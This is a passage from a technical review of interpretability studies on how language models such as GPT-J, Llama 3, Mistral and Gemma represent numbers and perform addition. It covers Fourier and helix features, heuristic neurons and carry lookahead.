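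They also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the rest were held at their average values. They then replaced the input to each of these neurons with a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

The third step is the weakest part of the account. Kantamneni and Tegmark know what goes into MLPs 14 to 18 and what comes out, but they couldn't isolate the computation that adds the angles. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities like the one for the cosine above. Small transformers can add with other methods based on circles, so the helix for a + b doesn't by itself identify the algorithm.

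The account also fits Llama 3.1 less well. The helix for a single number worked in all three models, but the helix for a + b had a weaker effect at the last position in Llama 3.1 than in GPT-J and Pythia. The researchers think Llama 3.1 uses a modified or additional algorithm, possibly because its MLPs have a different design. All three models have a single token for every number and every sum in the experiment, so differences in tokenization can't explain the weaker effect.

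A model might use circles because small errors in position along a line, as on the slow dial, are enough to change the answer. A line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But for sums below 100, adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### Why the embedding test fails for single digits

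All of these experiments depend on tokens for whole numbers:

| Model | Tokenizer | Numbers added | Accuracy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | Learned from text frequency | 0 to 260 | 99.7% | One token |
| GPT-J | Learned from text frequency | 0 to 99 | 80.5% | One token |
| Pythia 6.9B | Learned from text frequency | 0 to 99 | 77.2% | One token |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Up to three digits | 0 to 99 | 98.0% | One token |

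(Pythia has one token for every number up to 557, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, which confirms that it doesn't split 42 or 147.)

A spectrum over the numbers 0 to 999 needs a thousand number embeddings, but Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral have only ten, one for each digit. A spectrum over ten points can't contain a wave with a period of 100. Even a peak at period 10 would mean little, because a gradual change from small to large digits would also produce one.

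The filter used on GPT-2 XL's output also can't be applied to a model that tokenizes each digit separately. The filter removes Fourier components from the logits of 521 number tokens, and such a model has no logits for multi-digit numbers.

A researcher therefore has to use the hidden states, the vectors inside the model, at the last digit of each number. Before the first layer, the vector at the last digit of 147 is the embedding of 7, the same as for 7, 17 and 27. These vectors repeat every ten numbers, so their spectrum will generally have peaks at periods such as 10, 5 and 2 before the model has computed anything. To show that a single-digit model has combined the digits, a researcher needs to find waves with periods longer than 10, or direct evidence about the tens and hundreds digits.

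Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B must need additional steps to combine its digit tokens, but they did not test this.

### A code for each digit in Llama 3 and Mistral

Levy and Geva (2025) make the most direct comparison between the two kinds of tokenizer in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2000 as text and took the vector at each number's last token, which in Mistral is only the last digit.

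For each digit of the number, they trained a probe that maps the vector to a point in a plane. The target for digit t is the point at angle 2πt/10 on a circle, so its output can be read like the ten-mark dial. They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated this with the numbers written in other bases.

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
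|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2000 (the whole number as one digit) | 0% | 0% |

The figures are averages over all but the earliest layers. In Mistral's best layer, the base-10 probes were right for every test number.

Low bases are at a disadvantage, because 2000 has 11 digits in base 2 and a single mistake makes the whole number wrong. Bases 9 and 11 give a fairer comparison because, like base 10, they need four digits for 2000. The large gap between these two bases and base 10 is strong evidence that both models make decimal digits especially easy to read, however the tokenizer splits the number.

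This result is more surprising for Llama 3 than for Mistral. Llama 3 represents 375 as a single token and must have learned from text that this token is related to those for 371 and 975, while Mistral only has to combine separate digits.

The probes are weaker evidence that the code is circular, because a linear map can send ten distinct digit vectors to ten points on a circle even if the model doesn't arrange them in a circle. For Llama 3, Levy and Geva also averaged the model's vectors by tens digit and plotted the two main components, and the digits followed a circular pattern. They don't report a similar plot for Mistral.

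They also tested whether Llama 3 uses the code. For every number from 0 to 999, they gave the model a prompt of the form "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the vector at the number along the two directions of one digit's probe. This is a half turn on a ten-mark dial, so it raises or lowers the digit by 5. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325.

| Digit changed | Exactly the intended answer | Close to the intended answer |
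|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counted as close if, for example, the changed digit was one step from its target. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time, and an intervention along a single line gave it less than 1% of the time. The circular directions clearly influence the answer, but the model rarely gave the exact result, and the researchers had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that Llama 3 may have other copies of the number or pass some of the information on before layer 3.

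The study did not include such an intervention on Mistral, the single-digit model. It shows that the vector at the last digit contains all the digits, but not that Mistral uses a circular code or adds with one.

Separate circles for each digit also differ from the helix in how they place neighboring numbers. On the helix's circle of period 100, 39 and 40 are 3.6 degrees apart. On a circle for the tens digit, 39 has the same position as 30, and 40 is 36 degrees away. GPT-J seems to have the helix's gradual spacing. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle of period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, and the remaining numbers landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95. A similar test at the last digit in Mistral or Qwen could show whether a model that reads one digit at a time builds a gradual scale in addition to its separate digits. Hindupur and colleagues found a line in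 Qwen2.5-7B that orders numbers by size, which suggests that this model does build one, at least for comparing numbers.

### Errors in multiples of ten

If a model combines a precise last digit with a rough estimate of the sum, its wrong answers should often be off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that such errors made up 93% of all errors in GPT-J, 73% in Phi-2, 87% in PaLM 2, and 100% in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

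Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too small in 46% of cases and 10 too large in 28%. Answers that were 10 too small were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry, which suggests that mistakes in carrying were not the main cause. The researchers think the fault lies in the last step, when the model converts the helix into token scores. Those scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score well. The scores also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which would explain why the model's wrong answers are more often too small than too large.

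Levy and Geva found that most of Llama 3 8B's errors in sums of seven numbers were multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which was often not the last.

This pattern is informative for Llama 3 because the model writes the whole answer as one token. The pattern would be much weaker evidence in a model that writes one digit per token. If such a model writes 1 · 7 · 8 instead of 1 · 8 · 8, it has gotten one token wrong, and the result is off by 10 however the model represents numbers. This could apply to PaLM 2, since its predecessor PaLM used single-digit tokens.

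Levy and Geva also tested close comparisons, which random four-digit prompts rarely include. They asked Llama 3 which of two numbers below 1000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was right for 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that relied on rough size alone should have done worst on the units. However, every number was a single token, so the result doesn't show how Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5 would do on such pairs.

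### How widely models share the code

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) argue that different models learn nearly the same periodic code for numbers. They compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each pair of models, they checked whether numbers that are similar in one are also similar in the other. Agreement was higher for numbers than for random word pieces. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

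They then designed a probe in which each internal feature corresponds to one sine wave, whose frequency, height and starting point the probe learns. They tested it on numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. The probes recovered the exact value with more than 80% accuracy in nearly every layer of six models, and failed mostly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others, so the way the models encode numbers seems to change little between layers.

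Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts worked much less well on ordinary text. Levy and Geva trained their probes on numbers without surrounding text, so it is uncertain how well the probes would work on numbers in sentences.

The study supports the word "universal" in its title only for three model families, all with multi-digit tokenizers. Its method requires such tokenizers because the probes classify numbers as values from 0 to 999 and the comparison of embeddings needs a token for each number. The study shows that models of different sizes from different developers share a code, but it doesn't include Gemma, Qwen, Mistral or any other model that splits numbers into single digits.

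### Spectral peaks without a usable code

Spectral peaks can also appear without any encoding that a model could use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of web text. The counts alone have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people often write round numbers. All four researchers from the 2024 study of GPT-2 XL worked on the paper, which cites that study as one of those that inferred too much from spectra.

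They trained several models of up to about 320 million parameters on the same text with Llama 3's tokenizer, including a transformer, a newer recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and updates an internal memory. All three had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. The scores below are adjusted for guessing, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

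| Source of the spectrum | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 |
| Token counts | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger wave at period 10 than the transformer, yet a probe couldn't find the last digit in its embeddings.

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. If the embeddings have no wave at a period or its harmonics (the faster waves that fit into it), a linear probe can't read the remainder better than chance. But the wave can be as strong as one likes and the probe can still do barely better than chance. Peaks are therefore necessary but not sufficient. (The first half holds for the logistic regression used in the study. Some other linear classifiers can beat chance even without a wave.)

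The proof of the second half uses a hypothetical model that stores each number as a single value, its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. If B is 0.001, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1 and are easy to separate from the rest. If B is 20, then 7, 17 and 27 lie at 7, 27 and 47, with numbers with all nine other endings between each pair. A linear classifier can cut this line into at most ten intervals, so for the numbers 0 to 999 it would be right at most 10.9% of the time. The wave at period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on the distance between the average positions of the ten groups of numbers that share a last digit. The classifier's accuracy also depends on how much those groups overlap.

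Changing the training text separated the two properties in transformers as well. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random one drawn according to the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes fell to chance. When they moved realistic sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. The peaks need only the frequencies of numbers, but a readable code depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. (The researchers also trained models on addition alone, with results that depended on the tokenizer.)

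This most affects the finding that eight models have the same strongest frequencies, because similar training text could produce it. The helix and the GPT-2 XL experiments are less affected, because in both cases researchers changed the proposed features and observed the effect on the answers.

Most large pretrained models encode numbers in a form that the probes can read. In eight models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the probes scored at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. None of the eight splits numbers into single digits. DeepSeek-V2 did, but DeepSeek-V3 has a token for every number from 0 to 999.

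Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. They probed the vector at the last token in a middle layer, where the model could have combined the number's parts.

| Model | Division by 7 | Division by 10 | Division by 100 | Division by 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −1 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 98 | 96 | 88 |
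| Llama 3 8B | −1 | 99 | 99 | 92 |

This is a weak test of whether Llama 3 carries information from one token to the next, though the paper uses it that way. Llama 3 splits 123456 into 123 and 456, so the last token already contains the remainder after division by 1000. If the researchers sampled the numbers uniformly, about 90% had six digits, and a probe that used only the last token could score about 90, close to the Llama models' scores. GPT-2 splits long numbers less regularly, so its higher scores are probably better evidence that it combines tokens. The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, but most of these models don't encode it in a readable form even for single-token numbers.

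In a model that tokenizes each digit separately, the last token alone determines a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, so the same test would have to start with division by 100. The probes for Mistral's tens and hundreds digits already meet this standard, but they don't show whether changing the model's internal representation of those digits would change the sum it writes.

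## Addition by many small heuristics

The trigonometric account explains addition by how a model stores numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead studied the neurons that produce the answer. They found that most of the important ones respond to a simple pattern, such as a sum between 240 and 270. Some of these neurons favor every answer that fits their pattern, and together they can single out one number. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics because the neurons apply separate rules of thumb rather than the steps of one procedure.

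### Finding the neurons

The researchers studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, which all have multi-digit tokenizers. Each prompt was a bare problem such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and an answer that fits in one token. Both Llama models solved 97% of the additions, but Pythia solved only 30% and GPT-J 23%. The researchers looked for each model's circuits using only the problems it had solved, so their evidence on addition in Pythia and GPT-J covers a minority of sums.

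They patched each attention head and MLP with its activity from a random second problem and measured

effect = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the answer to the original problem, r′ is the answer to the second problem, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is large when the patch moves probability from r to r′.

The circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B contains all the MLPs but only six attention heads. The first MLP adds information about each number at the number's own position. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers that end in 8. Head 16.21 then copies the first number to the last position, head 15.13 copies the second, and head 2.2 copies the operator. Probes could read the answer reliably only at the last position and only from layer 16 on, so the later MLPs must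 produce it.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched single neurons in these later MLPs. The 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. They analyzed each operator separately because the important neurons for each pair of operators overlapped by only 54% on average.

Their faithfulness score differs from the one defined earlier. They replace everything outside the circuit with its average activity over all arithmetic prompts, then divide the right answer's logit by the highest logit to score the model. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the score is 0.95. With a baseline of 0.50, faithfulness is 0.90, even though the model would write the wrong number. The reported value of 0.97 for the addition circuit therefore shows that the right answer's logit stays close to the highest, but not that it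 is always the highest.

### Five types of heuristic

The table gives an example of each type from Llama 3 8B. The first part of a neuron's number is its layer.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | 24.12439: differences from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | 29.1647: differences divisible by 8 |
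| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | 31.2919: sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | 30.8806: favors 0 in subtraction |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | 24.9306: quotients 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Some neurons respond to the result and directly raise the scores of matching answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, and their output often doesn't correspond to likely answers. The researchers think this second group supplies information to later layers.

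To label a neuron, the researchers listed all the problems that fit a heuristic and took an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For heuristics about the result, they instead took the problems where the neuron did most to raise the right answer's score. If the two lists shared at least 60% of their problems, the neuron got the label. This procedure labeled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator, some of them with several heuristics. The percentage is probably high partly because there were many labels to match, with every interval, remainder and digit pattern counted as a separate candidate.

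### One sum worked through

Llama 3 can answer 147 + 108 with any of 1,000 tokens from 0 to 999. As an invented example, suppose that neurons for four patterns are active:

| Pattern | Number of answers it favors |
|---|---|
| From 240 to 270 | 31 |
| 5 as the tens digit | 100 |
| Divisible by 5 | 200 |
| Odd | 500 |

Only 255 fits all four. Another 16 answers fit three of them, including 245, 250 and 155. If every pattern adds s to the logit of each answer it favors, and the logits are otherwise equal, the probability of 255 is

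P(255) = 1 / (1 + 16e^(−s) + 148e^(−2s) + 483e^(−3s) + 352e^(−4s))

Of the possible answers, 16 fit three of the patterns, 148 fit two, 483 fit one and 352 fit none. With s = 1, the right answer ranks first but has a probability of only 1.7%. With s = 5, which could happen if five neurons respond to each pattern, its probability is 90%. Many weak neurons can therefore produce a confident answer together, even though each pattern alone leaves dozens or hundreds of candidates.

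Real neurons can combine patterns. The ten tokens that neuron 31.9208 favors most are the numbers from 250 to 259, which fit the patterns in both of the first two rows of the table.

Without the tens-digit neurons in the example, 245, 255 and 265 have the same score. Errors of exactly 10, which are common in GPT-J, therefore fit both the heuristics account and the trigonometric one.

### What happens without the heuristics

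Nikankin and colleagues tested each heuristic separately by setting its neurons to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on problems that didn't. The model still solved most of the problems that fit, as one would expect if several other heuristics support each answer.

In a second test, they listed the heuristics that should apply to a problem and switched off the neurons that matched them best. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply.

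They also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The unsolved problems had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of heuristics didn't cause the failures. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons don't activate on problems that fit their pattern, and others support the right answer only weakly.

To find out when the heuristics develop, the researchers examined Pythia 6.9B every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristic neurons found in the final model appeared gradually. At each point, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of all heuristic neurons. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers conclude that heuristics were the main mechanism from early on.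 But Pythia first did arithmetic well at step 23,000, so the analysis can't show how the ability first arose.

### The dispute with the trigonometric account

Nikankin and colleagues call the earlier Fourier findings a partial view. They point out that the main evidence came from GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning on addition, and that models also use many heuristics that build on such features. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that an explanation must cover both how a model represents numbers and how its components transform them. They present the helix and the Clock algorithm as the first such explanation of a language model's arithmetic.

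The two descriptions can apply to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave with period 5, cos(2π(n − 2)/5). The input is 1 when n divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, 0.31 when the remainder is 1 or 3, and −0.81 when it is 0 or 4. If the neuron activates only when its input is above 0.5, it responds to exactly the numbers with a remainder of 2. Nikankin and colleagues found that neuron 17.1463 in Llama 3 8B responds to this remainder in the numbers being added.

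Digit patterns can arise in the same way. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 55 is above 0.95 only within about five numbers of each peak. A neuron with its threshold at 0.95 would respond roughly to the numbers whose tens digit is 5. Adding a straight line to the wave could limit the response to those numbers within a single hundred, which form a range.

Some heuristics don't fit this picture. Llama 3 8B has neurons for differences divisible by 8 and products divisible by 13, but the helix's periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. However, these examples come from subtraction and multiplication, and the Clock algorithm describes addition.

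Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their description of GPT-J's neurons by replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, and the model kept most of its performance. Switching off a heuristic neuron is a less direct and weaker test of its label, because it also removes anything the neuron does that the label doesn't capture. An equivalent test of the labels would set each neuron's activity to the value its label predicts and check whether the model can still add.

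The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts still disagree about how the neurons are organized. In the Clock algorithm, early neurons read a and b separately and build a representation of the sum, which later neurons turn into an answer. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this intermediate stage. Yet Nikankin and colleagues' examples suggest a similar order. Of the 16 labeled neurons they show, five of the six from layers 16 and 17 respond to the numbers in the problem, while the later ones mostly respond to the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses together.

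*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) offers evidence that the two descriptions overlap. In a Llama model, a small set of addition neurons falls into groups by period. Each neuron writes to the pair of directions that encodes its period, so a neuron that looks like a modulo heuristic can be producing a Fourier feature. Changing these features at layer 18 changed the model's answers to both addition problems and problems about cyclic concepts, even though the researchers had found the features using addition alone. This favors a shared intermediate representation, which separate rules for individual answers wouldn't require.

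In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest a third view, that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-position circuits, in which each group of neurons controls one digit of the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron for even sums belonged to the units group, and one for sums from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They call this a small, preliminary check. The range from 900 to 999 is equivalent to a hundreds digit of 9, so the second example fits both a range heuristic and a digit-position circuit. Ranges that cross a hundreds boundary, such as 280 to 320, would be more informative.

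*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) interprets probe results from Llama 3 8B Instruct as evidence that the model computes sums instead of memorizing them. Probes identified the sum almost perfectly from layer 19 on, but the right token usually became the model's top prediction only near the end, most often at layer 30 of 32. However, each probe only had to distinguish sums within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, so the last digit was enough. The results also fit a bag of heuristics, which can compute answers to new problems without storing each one.

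### The same problem in symbols, words and code

If heuristic neurons perform arithmetic in general, they should also be active when a problem isn't written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote the same problems in symbols, as Python code and as word problems, all with single-token answers. Accuracy varied considerably with the format. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of multiplications in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

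For each operator and format, the researchers ranked neurons using 100 solved problems and kept the top 200 in each late layer. They then looked for neurons in all three lists. The table shows the results for addition.

| Model | Shared neurons | With a heuristic label | Same types in all three formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 661 | 492 | 44.3% | 4.8% |
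| Llama 3.2 1B | 332 | 203 | 36.0% | 4.2% |

In the 8B model, the lists shared about a quarter of their neurons, while random lists of this size would share less than one neuron. Naganna and colleagues kept the shared neurons and replaced the other late MLP neurons with their average activity, which was enough for nearly full faithfulness on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

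The evidence that neurons keep the same function is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that shared neurons consistently belong to the same types of heuristic, but across the four operators, only 30.6% of neurons in the 8B model had exactly the same set of types in every format. Many of the rest partly matched, since the sets for two formats overlapped by 75% on average.

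The researchers also took problems that a model had solved in words or code but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that most of these failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment supports this only for the late MLPs. By that stage, the neurons' activity may already contain the answer, so copying it would correct the output wherever the error began. For example, the attention heads could have brought the wrong information to the last position. The researchers didn't compare attention heads or early layers across formats.

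### What a single-digit model would need

All this evidence comes from models with multi-digit tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, because the methods people use to add depend on separating numbers into digits.

The difference is greatest for heuristics about the result. In Llama 3 8B, 79% of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to shared addition neurons on symbolic problems concern the result, not the numbers being added. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 have no token for 255, so a neuron can promote only digits, not that answer or all the answers from 240 to 270. The table shows what the four patterns from the worked example would have to do instead. It is a prediction from the tokenization, not an experimental result.

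| Pattern | First digit | Second digit, after 2 | Third digit, after 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 240 to 270 | Favors 2 | Favors 4 to 7 | No preference |
| 5 as the tens digit | No preference | Favors 5 | No preference |
| Divisible by 5 | No preference | No preference | Favors 0 and 5 |
| Odd | No preference | No preference | Favors odd digits |

In Llama 3, all four patterns influence the same choice. In a single-digit model, no step uses all four, and only the range helps with the first digit. The range is enough to choose the first digit of 255, but 147 + 352 = 499 and 147 + 353 = 500 are harder because a neuron for sums from 490 to 510 would favor both 4 and 5. Llama 3 can separate the two answers with neurons for the last digit. A single-digit model would have to use the units digits before it writes anything, perhaps through neurons that respond to a narrow range combined with a carry.

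Some evidence suggests that models don't have this information in time. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) probed models just before they wrote the hundreds digit of a sum. In Llama 3, which writes all three digits at once, the probes could recover every digit of the result. In Gemma and Mistral, probe accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. A modulo heuristic for the complete sum would therefore have little of the information it needs at that step.

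Whether a number is divisible by 5 depends only on its last digit, but divisibility by 8 depends on its last three. A neuron for multiples of 8 would therefore need to take account of the digits the model has already written, favoring 6 after 25 (to make 256) and 4 after 26 (to make 264).

In a single-digit model, the heads would also have to collect each number's digits from several positions, as in the greater-than task, unless earlier heads had already combined them. In Llama 3 8B, each number's token contained everything the heads needed to copy, so blocking information from earlier tokens to the two numbers had no effect on the circuit's performance.

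Searches found no study that sorts the arithmetic neurons of Gemma, Mistral, Llama 2 or Qwen into these types and switches them off, though one may exist. Yan studied Mistral 7B and two Qwen models with probes and the logit lens, which don't identify heuristic neurons. Baeumel and colleagues examined individual neurons in Gemma 2 9B and found none sensitive to the units digit while the model was preparing the hundreds digit. This fits the prediction for the first step, but they didn't classify the neurons by heuristic or examine the later steps.

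The closest evidence is about comparison, not addition. Hindupur and colleagues found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that compare two numbers only within a limited range, which makes them similar to range heuristics. A model with single-digit tokens can therefore have neurons of this general kind.

A direct test of addition would need a separate analysis for each output digit. A researcher could give Qwen 2.5 the problem 147 + 108, then the same problem followed by the first digit of the answer, 2, and then by the first two, 25. At each step, the researcher would record which pairs of numbers activate a neuron and which of the ten digits it favors. Switching off the neurons that respond to a pattern should affect only the step where that pattern matters. For example, switching off neurons that respond to odd sums should impair the model's prediction of the third digit of 255 but not the first two.

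## Adding digit by digit: separate circuits and the problem of carries

In 147 + 255 = 402, the units add up to 12, so 1 is carried to the tens. The tens then add up to 10, so 1 is carried to the hundreds, which makes the first digit 4. Without the carry from the units, the tens would add up to 9 and the first digit would be 3. A model with single-digit tokens therefore has to account for the carry from the units before it writes the first digit, while Llama 3 has to compute all three digits in one step.

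### How far ahead models look

*The Lookahead Limitation* trained probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers and tested them on 500 others. In Llama 3 8B, the probes could recover all three digits of the sum just before the model wrote the answer. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which tokenize each digit separately, they recovered the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit less than 24% of the time.

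The researchers conclude that Mistral and Gemma don't use the units when they write the hundreds digit. The probes don't quite show this, because the hundreds digit depends on the carry from the units, not on the units digit of the answer. Both 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 give the units digit 2, but only 7 + 5 produces a carry. A model could track the carry without representing the units digit, so a probe trained to detect the carry would be a better test.

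From these results, the researchers propose a one-digit lookahead rule. To write a digit, the model adds up the digits in that column and estimates the carry from the next column to the right, ignoring everything beyond it. If t is the sum of the digits in that next column and the problem has k numbers (up to ten), the carry lies between

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + k − 1) / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down and k − 1 is the largest carry that the next column could itself receive. If the two values are equal, the rule uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

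For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the ones digits. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the rule gives the correct first digit, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, or 10 with a carry. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 but 10/10 is 1, the rule gives 3 instead of 4 half the time.

The researchers tested the rule with 100 problems for each of five situations. The table shows how often the models wrote the correct hundreds digit.

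| Situation | Example | Rule | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

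Llama 3 scored at least 99% in all five situations. Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their mistakes where the rule predicts them, but far fewer than it predicts. The problems in the fourth row always have a carry from the units and those in the fifth never do, so a model that ignored the units would average about 50% over the two rows. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma 83.5%, so both must get some information from the units, though they use it unreliably.

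### More than two numbers

Adding more numbers allows larger carries, so the rule requires a guess more often. The paper predicts accuracy by counting each possible column sum once. For two numbers, only one of the 19 sums from 0 to 18 requires a guess, which gives 97.4%. But the sums aren't equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the rule requires a guess in 10% of problems and its accuracy should be 95%. When adding k numbers with random digits, it requires a guess in about (k − 1)/10 of problems.

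The table compares both predictions with the accuracy of the first digit when the prompt contained no solved example.

| Numbers added | Prediction in the paper | Prediction for random digits | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | about 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | about 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | about 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | about 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

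The paper's predicted accuracy falls to 54% for adding eleven numbers. With one solved example in the prompt, both models came closer to the predictions but still did worse than the rule on the longest problems.

The similar decline is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because a model with one digit of lookahead could do better than choosing randomly between two carries. Suppose the tens digits of four numbers add up to 17. The carry into the hundreds is 2 only if the units digits add up to at least 30, which happens in about 2% of cases. A model that had learned this from its training text would choose 1 and almost always be right. The rule is therefore an upper limit only for single-digit models that guess at random, though the researchers treat it as a limit for all single-digit models.

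Carries can't explain all of the decline. The units digit never receives a carry, yet when adding four numbers, Mistral got it right only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%. Their complete answers were right 42% and 38% of the time. These models evidently also have trouble adding four digits in a single column.

### The same problem between Llama 3's tokens

Llama 3 has no trouble with 147 + 255, but it needs two tokens to write a six-digit answer. For 231234 + 124514 = 355748, it writes 355 and then 748. The first token depends on whether the last three digits of the two numbers add up to 1,000 or more.

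The researchers tested Llama 3 on 100 addition problems in each of three situations. It did well when there were no carries and when the carry started in the hundreds, as in 111721 + 111435. When the hundreds digits added up to 9 and the carry came from the tens, as in 111382 + 111634, its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that Llama 3 also looks only one digit ahead, despite its longer tokens.

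The experiment shows that the carry problem moves to the boundary between tokens, but not that Llama 3 looks at exactly one digit, because a rough estimate of the sum would produce the same errors. The sum in the difficult example, 382 + 634 = 1,016, is just above the threshold of 1,000, while the sum in the easier one, 721 + 435 = 1,156, is well above it. Problems such as 505 + 503 = 1,008 would distinguish the two explanations, because the hundreds digits alone determine the carry but the sum is close to the threshold.

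### Finding neurons for each digit

All three researchers on that paper also worked on *Modular Arithmetic*, in which Baeumel and colleagues looked for the neurons that produce each digit. They studied three models that write a three-digit answer as one token (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B). In an appendix, they added Gemma 2 9B, which writes each digit as a separate token.

They ran each model on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carries or borrowing. For each digit position, they sorted the problems by the pair of digits there. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same units group because both contain 7 + 1. They then calculated a Fisher score for every MLP neuron:

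F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

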